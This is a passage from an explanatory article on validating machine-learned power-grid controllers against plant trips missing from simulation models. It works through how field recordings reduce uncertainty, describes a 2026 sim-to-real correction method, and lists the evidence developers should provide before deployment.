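These controllers are less affected by trips missing from the simulation models, but they can still leave the grid unprepared for the next fault. If one recommends loading a line to 95 percent of its limit and nearby solar plants then lose 500 megawatts after a fault, the replacement power could overload the line. A human operator might not notice this danger, because the software used to check the recommendation may use the same plant models.

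### What field data can add

In the 10,000-fault example, recordings of real faults can reduce the uncertainty that more simulation cannot. Suppose engineers compare the simulator with 60 real faults and find no trip that the simulator lacks. If such a trip existed and occurred independently in 1 of 20 faults, the chance of never seeing it would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. The chance that the model lacks the trip therefore falls from 5 percent before the comparison to about 0.24 percent after it, and the added failure rate falls from 0.0025 to about 0.0001. This works only if the 60 faults are as varied and severe as future ones, and a firmware update could make the recordings out of date.

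Researchers can also use recordings to correct the simulator. Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy*, train a neural network to predict the difference between a grid operator's simulation and the measured response. The corrected prediction is

next state = operator's simulation + learned correction

When the grid changes, the method retrains part of the neural network on a few new recordings and some old ones, so that the network stays accurate on both. A controller could then train on the corrected simulator.

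So far, Mukherjee and colleagues have tested this only in simulation, on a 68-bus grid with a second simulation standing in for the real grid. The method suits errors like the one in their introductory example, where oscillations among 20 generators die out in about three seconds with strong damping but last more than eight with weaker damping and connections. Every disturbance contains evidence of such an error, but the network cannot learn from recordings about a trip that has never occurred.

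### What evidence to ask for

Before a learned controller acts on a real grid, its developer should be able to show where the plant models came from. For each important plant, the documentation should list the supplier, the firmware version, the source of the settings, and the protections that are enabled, disabled or left out. A controller trained on a shared grid model inherits the errors in every plant model it contains, including settings that differ from those in the field. Even identifying the right model can be difficult. NERC struggled to match individual plants with planners because it had not requested enough information, so it used the interconnection-wide models for its comparison.

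The developer should also list the real disturbances the simulator has reproduced. At least one should include unexpected trips, which the simulator should predict without an engineer entering them by hand or tuning the model to the event. Passing a model quality test is not enough, because Plant M's model passed ERCOT's check and the plant still performed badly. If no suitable recording exists, the developer should say so and limit the controller's authority.

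Finally, someone other than the developer should test the controller with trips that its training model lacks. The tester could disconnect plants one at a time and in groups, make some trips depend on the controller's own actions, and increase the lost generation until the controller fails. A grid operator could then compare that loss, in megawatts, with losses in past disturbances. Runs in which the solver fails should be reported as untested, so that a controller does not appear to pass when 19 of 20 cases produced no result.
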